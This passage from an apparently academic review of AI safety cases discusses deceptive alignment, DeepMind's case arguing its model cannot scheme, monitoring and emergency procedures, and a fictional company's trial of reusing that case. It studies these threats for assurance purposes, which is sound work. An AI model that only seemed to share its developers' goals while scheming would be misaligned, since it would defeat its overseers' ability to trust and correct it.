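The example also partly resembles a catalogue. Deceptive alignment, in which a model only seems to share its developers' goals, is a flaw inside the model, so on a railway it would count as a safety concern rather than a hazard. Analysts who began with people and infrastructure would ask what the deceptive model could reach and damage. The reviewers of DeepMind's case took this approach and found routes to harm without deception. Feakins and colleagues separately claim that the list of hazardous events is complete, but they leave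 the support for that claim until later.

Feakins and colleagues say that existing cases ignore the rest of a system's lifecycle, which is partly unfair to Goemans and colleagues, whose template includes monitoring, revision and an emergency procedure. Feakins and colleagues have a better point about how the template uses these measures, because it attaches them directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without arguing that they would be enough.

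Bloomfield and Rushby use evidence from aviation to argue for more effort on the early steps. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements. When such systems failed, the requirements were wrong or incomplete, often because engineers had misjudged a hazard. Evaluations of frontier models mostly resemble the checking step. The earlier steps require knowing where the system will be used, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect the companies that build applications to do them, and ask which general claims about a model would help those companies most.

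*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases depend on a fixed design and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. The paper therefore proposes reusable templates that developers update whenever testing or use reveals something new. The templates allow several kinds of claim and evidence, so a claim that a model lacks an ability can be used alongside comparisons with an existing system, expert judgement and data from operation. Continual updating would handle expiry better than a fixed period of four months, provided that someone has the authority to stop using the model if the updated safety case no longer holds.

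*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of whether an application builder can reuse a model developer's inability argument. The builder was an invented company whose robots work alongside people, and it wanted a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a small team playing the company's staff tried to use DeepMind's scheming case as the safety case for a component. They could not resolve their serious doubts about its relevance.

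The team made progress only after changing the system and the decision they were assessing. They limited the agent to the product development team and widened the system to include how the company develops software and the surroundings in which its robots work, which gave them more places to add safeguards. They also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less critical one, whether to invest in further controls and evidence. They still lacked evidence that the new controls would work, and they did not reach an estimate of the remaining risk. The company was fictional, so the trial cannot show how a real one would fare, but Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers should supply safety cases for their models that customers can build into their own, which developers do not currently do.
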